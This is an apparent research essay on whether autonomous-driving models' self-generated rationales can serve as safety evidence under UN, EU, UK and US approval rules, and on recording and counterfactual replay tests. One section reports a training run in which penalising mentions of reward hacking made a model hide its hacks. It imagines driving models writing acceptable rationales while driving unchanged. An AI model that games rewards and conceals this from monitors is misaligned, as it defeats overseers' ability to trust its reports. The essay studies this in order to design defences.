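*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) makes the broadest case for explanations as safety evidence. It argues that explanations can help people take control in an emergency, help engineers find faults, expose security weaknesses, guide improvements and show regulators that a system follows the rules.

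Their most persuasive example is a 35 mph sign that security researchers altered with a sticker. A Tesla read it as 85 mph and accelerated. If the car had displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", a passenger might have understood the mistake and intervened. Such a message would be useful in a supervised car, but UL 4600 assumes no human supervision, so a safety case under that standard can't rely on an alert passenger. Engineers could still use a log of these messages to find the fault.

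In their own experiment, they showed six driving clips to Video-LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about video. It correctly explained three real clips. In three simulated ones, it accepted a false suggestion that a car turning right was turning left, invented a red light, and claimed that a car that ran a red light had moved because the light turned green. The last error is the worst kind for an assessor, because it makes a dangerous action sound lawful. The researchers picked the clips and questions deliberately, and the model wasn't driving, so the experiment shows that such errors happen but not how often.

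The opposing view is that an assessor should judge the car by what it does. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman defines "acceptably safe" as meaning that "the loss rate is acceptably low, but it's not going to be zero". An intelligible reason for a collision does not reduce the harm to the pedestrian. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) takes a statistical approach and finds that its methods largely work whatever technology the car uses, though machine learning needs extra care because a model may do well only on data like those it has already seen.

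The two views disagree over that caveat. If there are enough tests and future driving resembles them, a low failure rate is sufficient and reasons add nothing. But by the same calculation as before, showing that a car fails to yield less than once in ten million encounters would take about 30 million encounters without a failure. A major software update could make much of that record outdated. Testing at crosswalks, however extensive, also wouldn't show what Car B does elsewhere.

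Knowing why a car yields therefore gives an assessor grounds to expect the same behaviour in places nobody has tested. The counterfactual tests provide that knowledge, and they would work just as well on a car that generates no rationales. They can't replace driving results, because a car may respond to pedestrians for the right reason and still brake too late.

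## What do UN and national approval rules ask for, and where could a rationale fit?

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary, but the law will soon require a company that wants to sell an automated car in Europe or Japan to have a safety case, which a government body will review. The requirement comes from UN Regulation No. 185 and UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which have nearly the same technical content.

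### Why there are two instruments

Under type approval, which the EU and Japan use, an authority examines and certifies a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The authority could reject a claim such as "the vehicle yields to pedestrians because it detects them" at that stage. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and NHTSA intervenes later through investigations and recalls, so nobody outside the company has to examine such a claim until a problem arises.

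The UN administers two separate treaties on vehicle regulations. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulations under the 1958 Agreement bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 Agreement also includes the United States, China and Canada, and its technical regulations are templates that each country decides how to use. GlobalAutoRegs records that a delegate proposed a task force to write only a 1958-style regulation. The American representative urged the drafting group not to exclude those three countries and announced that the US would sponsor a global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement.

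Under mutual recognition, one authority's approval counts in many countries. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the authorities' powers also covered authorities that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. According to UNECE, the UK's representative answered that it covered only the authority that grants the approval. If that authority mistook plausible rationales for proof of why the car acted as it did, the other countries would normally still accept the car.

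### Adopted in June, but not yet in force

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted both texts on June 24, 2026. The United States voted in favour, along with China, Japan and Europe, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

On July 30, the United Nations (2026) formally notified the countries in the 1958 Agreement of "draft" Regulation No. 185. The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force six months later, on January 30, 2027, unless more than one-fifth of those countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the time until entry into force as roughly one month, which is shorter than this procedure takes. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation yet, is not bound by it.

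GTR No. 26 needs no such waiting period, but it doesn't directly affect manufacturers. Each country in the 1998 Agreement starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law. A country that can't do so must notify WP.29 in writing and explain why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The American law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its own regulations.

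### What manufacturers have to provide

Both instruments cover systems that perform the whole driving task, including those that may ask a person to take over. The manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Manufacturers can therefore choose much of their evidence, and they could include rationales. But the rules can't require rationales from every manufacturer, because they don't mandate any particular technology and many driving systems generate no text.

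Neither Sidley nor Inside Global Tech mentions rationales in describing these duties, but a manufacturer could bring them in under each one:

| Duty | What the manufacturer provides | Where rationales could go | When an authority might ask for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Procedures for managing safety from design to retirement | In the procedure for finding hazards | If that procedure depends on them |
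| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence | As evidence for a claim | If a claim cites them |
| Testing | Results from simulation, tracks and roads | In the log of each test | If a test result is hard to explain |
| Audit | Access to processes and records | Among the records | If the auditor is checking how staff use them |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Investigations and reports of safety-relevant events | In the report of an event | If the cause is in dispute |

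Rationales would fit most easily into the safety management system. A manufacturer might have engineers read the rationales from every hard-braking event and replay any event whose rationale cites an object nobody can see. An auditor can check whether the engineers do this, how many faults they find and how many they miss. None of this requires the rationales to be faithful. The rules call for periodic independent audits, internal and external, so the manufacturer would have to keep the procedure working after the car goes on sale.

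Rationales are a greater risk in the safety case. An authority that reviewed only the rationales would approve both Car A, which slowed for pedestrians in the earlier example, and Car B, which slowed for crosswalks. But under the draft GTR, authorities could require demonstrations, audits or further tests to substantiate a manufacturer's claims. An examiner could ask for a track test with a dummy pedestrian and no crosswalk, which Car B would probably fail.

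Manufacturers could also use simulation to test the claims in a rationale. The rules require simulation tools to be credible and their limitations to be known, and a manufacturer that erased pedestrians from recorded images would need to meet the same standard. This matters because simulated images may change how a model behaves. CARLA's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo 1.5 and probably made it rely more on text.

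The driving requirements concern behaviour. Under the draft that Sidley quotes, the system must detect and respond to whatever matters for its driving. A rationale that mentions a pedestrian is at best weak evidence of detection, and the response can be observed without a rationale. Under another clause, when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The planned trajectory is better evidence of whether the car was going to brake than a statement of intent, although the word "aim" seems to make such a statement relevant. Uber's 2018 test car would have had trouble meeting this clause, because its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

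After a crash, manufacturers will have to provide information that helps authorities interpret the data from the DSSAD, the recorder for automated driving. This is probably where they would be most tempted to misuse a rationale. Even if the car had generated no text, a company could run the recorded images through a language model that wasn't driving the car and submit the resulting readable account as the interpretation.

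### Monitoring after approval

A manufacturer must monitor how its cars perform in service, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to update its list of hazards. The drafters' guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as a critical event. Cruise's reports about the San Francisco crash show the danger of letting a company report on its own crash. Attaching a rationale could make such a report seem more objective than it is.

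Rationales could also be used in fleet-wide statistics, but much simpler measures are available. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks riskier on the measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. A manufacturer that wanted to use odd rationales as a warning sign should have to show that they add information beyond these two measures, which any car with suitable sensors can record.

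Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council propose that a system should promptly tell the user if it has stopped the procedure for handing back control, and why. For example, it might report that the user wasn't ready in time. Software can give that reason without a language model by looking up which condition ended the procedure. Using a language model to generate the reason would add a chance of error to a message that could otherwise be exactly right.

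### The guidance on evidence

A separate Guidance and Interpretation Document will help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently. The drafters dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes at one meeting in July 2026. The document went to WP.29 for consideration in November, and WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

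The guidance explains how to structure a safety case, what evidence can support each requirement, how to judge a simulation and how to run confirmatory tests. It can't introduce new obligations, so even a passage favouring rationales wouldn't require anyone to produce them. UNECE's outline of the May draft doesn't list vehicle-generated explanations as a topic.

The drafters did discuss what "competent and careful" means. A July proposal for the guidance treats the phrase as a level of safety that is the same for every technology, and asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. A manufacturer might, for instance, state how often careful drivers hit pedestrians on similar streets and compare its own cars with that rate. A rationale written by the car, such as "slow down, a child may run out from behind the van", would not affect that comparison, even if it sounded careful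 to a reviewer.

Canada submitted a paper on verifying the traceability of safety claims in November 2025. Traceability means a reviewer can follow each claim back to its evidence. Rationales could be fully traceable and still mislead. The developer in the pedestrian example could link its claim to 2,900 stored sentences, each with a time, a model version and the matching video. A reviewer could trace every link and still have no evidence that the pedestrians caused the car to yield.

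In September 2026 the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Until the drafters fix this, authorities will have to use their own judgement in some places, so two authorities could give the same rationales very different weight.

### The UN's slower work on artificial intelligence

Transparency came up early in the UN's discussions of AI in vehicles. In September 2022, France's expert called it the basis for trust and said it was important to be able to check that AI systems work properly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A year later, the carmakers' association OICA presented a draft resolution with definitions, a review of how vehicles use AI and an analysis of AI's effect on test methods.

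In January 2024 the working party on automated vehicles downgraded the resolution to a "guidance document" because the work wasn't mature enough. Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse a text that would keep changing, while OICA wanted an endorsed version as a foundation. WP.29 adopted it that June, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) lists its recommendations. Developers should consider safety, security, the environment and society, validate AI systems before deploying them, and respect data protection law, but the list does not include explainability.

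Another recommendation is that software updates should not significantly modify a certified function unless certification resumes. This would not necessarily keep rationales reliable. When NVIDIA rewarded a small version of Alpamayo-R1 only for good explanations, the model's rationales matched its trajectories less often, while close encounters became slightly rarer. An update like that might leave the certified driving function as safe as before, so the manufacturer might not need a new approval, even though the old test results for the rationales would no longer apply.

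In March 2025 the UK and Germany proposed a working group on AI. Manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but approval authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). WP.29 agreed to set up the group, which the UK, Japan and the United States co-chair. It will review existing standards and research and write guidance on best practice, so it has no mandate to write binding rules.

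This gap in expertise is a good reason for caution about rationales. An examiner with no established method for auditing a neural network will welcome evidence in plain English, but will struggle to notice that the network would have driven the same way without the rationale.

The group planned to finish its reference document within a year, but GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) describes it as still unfinished in June 2026. WP.29 extended the deadline to June 2027. The group has limited the document's use cases to driving functions and listed risks at five stages, from specifying an AI system to monitoring it in use. When WP.29 revised the group's terms of reference in March 2026, Sweden supported the change but said that someone will also need to clarify how authorities should assess AI in the longer term.

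ISO/PAS 8800 may influence the result. The group heard a presentation on it in June, and one proposal would use its nine safety properties for data, including traceability and verifiability, as a common basis for checking AI systems. These properties would help an authority ask where Alpamayo's training labels came from and who verified them. They would not show whether the trained model's rationales were faithful, since accurate labels describe the reason an observer would give.

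In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested instead that manufacturers run an AI management system covering data, training, testing, changes and monitoring, alongside their existing management systems for safety and cybersecurity. The main advantage is that authorities would not need special tests for AI products or a new approval for each model update. But a well-run process can still produce unfaithful rationales, and an audit would not reveal them unless the process included counterfactual tests.

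### Japan's paper on end-to-end systems

In July 2026 the UN drafting group discussed end-to-end systems, which drive with a single AI model. In October Japan presented a paper on them that comes closer to the subject of rationales than any other UN document. Japan sees benefits such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It also worries that outsiders can't see how the model decides, that the model's behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

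A rationale answers the first worry only if it is faithful. It doesn't help with reproducibility and may make it worse, since Alpamayo-R1's text usually varies with the random seed. When investigators look for root causes, a rationale can give them a hypothesis to test. A regulator who accepted rationales as a full answer to Japan's paper would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. A new drafting group is due to first meet in The Hague on December 7–11, 2026. In its request for a mandate, the group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

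The group's terms of reference require proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. A duty to explain each manoeuvre in words would fit these terms badly because it would favour models that generate text. Makers of both modular and end-to-end systems could meet a duty to reproduce a decision on request, so that would fit better. It would also be more useful to an investigator who wanted to test a rationale.

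The UK and its approval agency have also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with some components. A supplier could then have its system audited once and sell it to several carmakers. Their paper warns that the parties might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could be unclear. This would matter for rationales if the supplier kept the model while the carmaker held the recordings, because neither could replay a crash without the other's cooperation.

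### The EU, the UK and the United States

The EU had rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure and technical specifications for approving their driving systems. The current consolidated version dates from March 24, 2026. The 2022 version already combined an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept with an audit of its safety management, physical tests, checks on simulation tools and in-service reporting. A manufacturer could include rationales in its safety concept, and the authority would face the same question about them as under the UN rules. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation No. 185 into its approval system soon after adoption.

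The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard to the UN's. It requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and the Act makes it a crime for that company to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety. The company therefore has a strong reason to word its claims carefully. It can easily defend the claim that the model generated a particular sentence, but the claim that the sentence explains why the car slowed could be false even if every stored rationale is authentic. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. They would use rationales for the same purpose as the NTSB and would also need to test them.

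In the United States, rationales are least likely to appear in the binding standards. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. By law, such standards must be objective, and manufacturers must be able to tell whether their vehicles meet them. A track test with a dummy pedestrian can satisfy those conditions, but a requirement that a car give "a good reason" for stopping could do so only if NHTSA also defined a test for whether the reason was true.

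Voluntary guidance leaves more room for rationales. NHTSA last published general guidance on automated driving in 2017, and its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* describes a plan to replace it chapter by chapter, with each draft released for public comment. Possible chapters include the safety case, testing methods, and data capture and reporting. The list NHTSA gave the UN group has no chapter on explainability, but any of those three could cover it. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027, so researchers who have measured the faithfulness of driving rationales can still submit their results.

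NHTSA has more direct control when a company asks for an exemption from federal standards, for example to sell a car without a steering wheel. It may grant the exemption on terms it considers appropriate, and under a process announced in 2025 it can change the operating terms as the system develops. The agency could therefore make access to stored rationales, and to the model version that generated them, a condition of operating the cars. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on its interim exemption guidance, which includes a section on the information that helps it review automated vehicles.

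NHTSA might want such access because rationales stored before crashes could help its staff decide which crash reports to examine first. From June 2025 to the end of the year, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Staff have to find a handful of possible defects among these reports. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

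## What would have to be recorded and tested before rationales could be relied on?

A manufacturer has a great deal of control over its cars' rationales. It chooses the labels the model learns from, the rewards that shape its text and the version installed in the car. After a crash, it usually holds both the recordings and the model, and it may have to pay damages or recall its cars if a rationale points to a fault in its software. The rationales can mislead even if everyone at the company is honest, because a model trained to write sensible reasons will also write them when the car drove badly.

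### Explanations between opposed parties

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial requests for explanations. When an engineer debugs her own company's model, the request is cooperative, and everyone wants the most informative answer. The request is adversarial when a loan applicant asks a bank why it refused the loan, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision and the bank therefore has no incentive to reveal a weakness.

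Researchers examined algorithms that explain a single decision after it has been made. Some estimate how much each input, such as income, contributed. Others look for a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. On a standard credit dataset, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different explanations based on such changes for each person. When four algorithms that estimate each input's contribution explained the same prediction by the same model, their answers differed markedly.

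A company can also influence explanations by choosing which model to use. Two models agreed on 94% of diabetes predictions, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. In another test, the explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

The company can therefore pick whichever plausible explanation suits it. Bordt and colleagues argue that nobody can prove the choice wrong, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. Even checking that an explanation is related to the model requires querying the model, and they say an examiner who can do that should ignore the explanation and test the model directly.

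The experiments were on tables of personal data, not driving models, but the argument applies well to a rationale that a manufacturer obtains after a crash by choosing the prompt and the model version. It applies less well to a rationale the car stored while driving, because the company made those choices before the crash. Manufacturers and safety agencies also have a partly cooperative relationship. Bordt and colleagues note that people have more reason to explain truthfully when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Carmakers and NHTSA are in that position, but Cruise still left the dragging out of its reports.

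An investigator can ask whether this version of the model would have braked if the pedestrian hadn't been in the images. This question is narrower than why the model braked, and anyone with the model and the inputs can test it without accepting that there is no true reason. The answer may depend on whether empty road or a lamppost replaces the pedestrian, but the investigator can make such choices instead of the manufacturer.

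### When training penalises the text

Training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that scores well without properly doing the task. The run wasn't part of any production model, and the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

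The last two figures are shares, so they understate the change. If there had been 100 hacks at the start and the number had grown by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The penalty probably caused the drop, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning.

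A driving model could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose it sometimes fails to slow for pedestrians at the kerb and writes rationales such as "keep speed past the pedestrian at the kerb", which reviewers mark down. Training could fix the driving, or it could teach the model to write "keep speed since the lane is clear" and drive exactly as before. This possibility should be taken seriously because when NVIDIA rewarded a small version of Alpamayo-R1 for good explanations alone, its rationales matched its trajectories less often.

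Google's result doesn't show that driving models do this. It comes from one small run of a general-purpose language model, and the penalty was for mentioning something bad. NVIDIA instead rewards similarity to an approved answer and, separately, consistency between the rationale and the trajectory. To settle the matter for a particular car, an assessor could ask for copies of the model from before and after each training stage that scored its text, and run them on the same scenes with and without the pedestrian. This would show whether the training improved the car's response to pedestrians or only its rationales.

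### Recording

The car should store every rationale as soon as the model generates it, together with the time, the planned trajectory and a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If each record's hash also covers the previous record's hash, deleting a record means the next record's hash no longer matches.

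A manufacturer that held the only copy could still rewrite the whole chain, so the car should regularly send its latest hash to someone outside the company, such as a regulator. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the road or the model. A crash could happen between two transmissions, so the recorder should also sign each record with a key that the manufacturer can't extract. These measures prove that nobody has altered the text since the car stored it, but they are no evidence that the text is true.

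Replay needs much more data than the rationale itself. Manalu and colleagues kept their comparisons between original and edited runs fair by holding constant the camera order, timestamps, image resizing, vehicle motion data, driving instructions, random seed and text-generation settings. A recorder would have to keep all of these. It should also save the images exactly as the network received them, because the compressed copies that a DSSAD might keep could lead to a different output.

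The images take up most of the space. If each is 576 by 320 pixels with three bytes per pixel, four cameras each recording ten images a second fill about 440 megabytes in 20 seconds. That is a lot for a crash recorder, but a modern storage chip can easily hold it, and the car has to keep the data permanently only after a triggering event.

The recording can include a hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to identify the version, instead of the model itself. The manufacturer can deposit one copy of each version with a trusted third party for all the cars that run it. A model with ten billion parameters takes 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

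### Replaying and testing

Investigators should first replay the recording unchanged and check that the system produces the same rationale and trajectory. If the outputs differ, investigators may be testing something other than the system that crashed, and they need to find the cause of the difference before they edit anything.

The next step is to remove the object that the rationale cites. In Manalu and colleagues' procedure, one program finds the object in the images, a second outlines it and follows the outline through the video, and people correct the mistakes. A third program then fills the gap with plausible background. Five people gave each of three such removal programs a score out of five. The best averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, probably because it also removes shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded a scene if any trace of the object remained, such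 as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights.

Alpamayo 1.5 cited 157 objects, which required 1,332 outlines, or between eight and nine per object. Those outlines cover only the images behind a single plan. Following one object for five seconds across four cameras, each taking ten images a second, could require 200 outlines. People can check that many by hand for one serious crash, but not for every minor incident.

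Manalu and colleagues erased the object but left the car's recorded motion unchanged, which could mislead a crash investigator. If the car had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, the model receives that braking as input and may keep braking after she is erased simply because the car was slowing down. Investigators should therefore begin the edited replay before the car first responded. They also need to let a simulated car follow each new plan, which means generating images from places the real car never was. Any flaws in those images add uncertainty to the result.

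Investigators should then restore the object and edit the rationale, comparing each change of meaning with a harmless paraphrase. Suppose the rationale was "slow down for the pedestrian at the crosswalk". The two tests can produce four combinations:

| With the pedestrian erased | With the rationale changed | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The slowing disappears | The trajectory changes | She caused the slowing, and the text may have carried part of her effect |
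| The slowing disappears | The trajectory stays the same | She caused it. The rationale was a true report but didn't steer the car |
| The slowing remains | The trajectory changes | The stated reason is doubtful, and a false rationale could affect the driving |
| The slowing remains | The trajectory stays the same | The stated reason is doubtful, and the text had little influence |

The bottom two rows are marked "doubtful" because a second hazard, such as a slower car ahead, might have been enough on its own to make the car slow down. Erasing both hazards, and then each one separately, would help check this.

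In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), at Mercedes-Benz's North American research division, automated every step of an earlier version of the test that Ding and colleagues later applied to driving questions. On 120 general questions about images, five models scored between 0.435 and 0.674 out of 1. The top score fell to 0.555 when a different language model planned the edits and marked the answers, but changing the image editor moved it by at most 0.03. An investigator who uses an automated marker should therefore choose it before seeing any results. The researchers recommend keeping the prompts, seeds, outlines and the marker's reasons so that others can audit the test.

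A result from one crash means little without error rates from similar scenes. For a crash at night, investigators could collect night-time scenes at crosswalks, use the same tests to establish what made the car slow, and count how often the rationale gave the correct cause. Suppose a pedestrian was present but was not the cause in 100 of these scenes, and the rationales cited the pedestrian in 10. The measured false-mention rate is 10%, but with so few scenes the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. If rationales cite the pedestrian 60% of the time when the pedestrian is the cause, the likelihood ratio is 6, with a range from about 3 to 12. The report should include that range, because a ratio of 3 is very weak evidence.

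An independent body should choose the scenes and edits in advance and publish every run, including those that don't fit its conclusion. The manufacturer could keep the model on its own premises as long as the examiners control the inputs, see all the outputs and check the hash of the weights. Staffing would be harder to arrange. Bordt and colleagues warn that an examiner would need considerable manpower even with complete access to the code and training data, and the NTSB's small staff already covers several modes of transport. A laboratory shared by several agencies would make more sense than a team at each one.

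### What defeats replay

The most obvious obstacle is that Alpamayo generates both its rationale and its trajectory partly at random. A stored seed reproduces both, provided the software draws its random numbers in the same order. Without the seed, investigators can run the model, say, 200 times and report how often each output appears. If the car keeps its speed in 120 of the runs, they know this was typical behaviour, but they can't tell which rationale accompanied it on the day of the crash.

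Less obviously, replaying a recording on a different chip can change the rationale. Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A neural network performs billions of such operations, and different chips group them differently. The discrepancies are usually harmless, but if "yielding" and "crossing" are almost equally likely as the next word, a tiny difference can determine which one the model produces, and every later word depends on that choice. The safest remedy is to replay the recording on the same kind of computer that was in the car, at the same numerical precision.

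A software update can prevent replay even if the manufacturer has kept the old weights, because the update may also change how the car crops images or which mathematical libraries it uses. The deposited copy therefore has to include the whole software package.

Missing sensor data is the hardest problem to repair. The crash may destroy part of the recording, or the recorder may have saved footage from only one of four cameras. Investigators can estimate the effect by removing the same data from complete recordings of similar scenes and counting how often the model's output changes. A replay from the remaining data is still informative if the output rarely changes, but if it changes often, investigators should report that they couldn't test the rationale.

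### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the box would record the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part that handles its ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is a reasonable hope if the governor follows explicit rules. A neural network's internal states don't come with an interpretation, so recording them wouldn't give an investigator the same explanation.

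*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. New records overwrite the oldest, as in a car's EDR. A driving rationale would go in the field for "robot decision code and reason".

Several details would have to change before such a box could support replay. The fields for the reason and the robot's version number are both optional, and without the version number investigators wouldn't know which model to run. The draft has no dedicated field for a random seed. Its checksum can reveal accidental damage, but because it isn't cryptographic, someone could alter a record and compute a new checksum to match. These were sensible choices for a first draft covering everything from toys to care robots, and Winfield's group expected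 autonomous vehicles to need their own standard.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines testable levels of transparency separately for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. This separation is useful for rationales because a passenger may want only a sentence on the dashboard, while an investigator also needs the inputs and the model.

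### Rehearsing an investigation

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) presents a fictional case to show how investigators might use a robot's black box. Rose, an elderly woman who lives with an assistance robot, falls in her kitchen, and the robot doesn't raise the alarm. The black box contains no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's central hub and had asked aloud for help with the problem.

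The investigators then use why-because analysis, linking events into a graph and checking for each link whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. They find that the lost connection is only part of the explanation. Partly from an interview with the cleaner, they work out that repeated disinfection had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors. Like a faithful rationale, the robot's spoken requests were true and useful but left out a cause the robot had no information about.

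The group planned three mock accidents with real robots, one of them involving an autonomous vehicle. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later exercise involving a powered suit that supports the wearer's upper body. Volunteers acted out the accident, and other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the wearer and witnesses and comparing their testimony with the black box data.

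The same format could test whether rationales help investigators or mislead them. Organisers would stage a crash in simulation, so that they knew the cause, and give the recordings to several teams. Some teams would receive a faithful rationale, some a plausible but false one, and some none. If the teams with the false rationale did worse than those with none, the difference would show how much harm an untested rationale can do. The organisers could then repeat the exercise with the replay results included, to see whether the tests prevent that harm.

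### Other ways to learn the reason

Logging detected objects and planned paths is the alternative that needs the least storage, and a stored trajectory shows whether the system planned to brake. The common format that the ITU focus group proposed would add each object's "age", normally the time since the system first detected it. An age that kept returning to zero would strongly suggest a fault like the one in Tempe, where the software discarded Elaine Herzberg's previous positions whenever it reclassified her. However, a VLA model has no object list to convert into this format, so its trajectory and the data for replay would be more useful to record.

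Investigators could also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a scene. They might train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a pedestrian was present. If the probe works on other scenes but finds no sign of the pedestrian in the activations from the crash, the network probably failed to detect the pedestrian. A positive result is less informative, because the network may have detected the pedestrian without using that information to steer. To test that, investigators would have to alter the activations and see whether the trajectory changed. The car doesn't need to record the activations, because an exact replay regenerates them. The method therefore requires the same data and access as the other tests, but its results take more expertise to interpret.

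A transparent planner removes more of the difficulty, because its steps are the explanation. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing them in disputes between opposed parties. A planner also usually gets its list of objects from a neural network, so a missed pedestrian would be just as hard to explain as before. And if carmakers find that VLA models drive better than transparent planners, regulators would have to weigh the benefit of easier crash explanations against the crashes that VLA models would have avoided.
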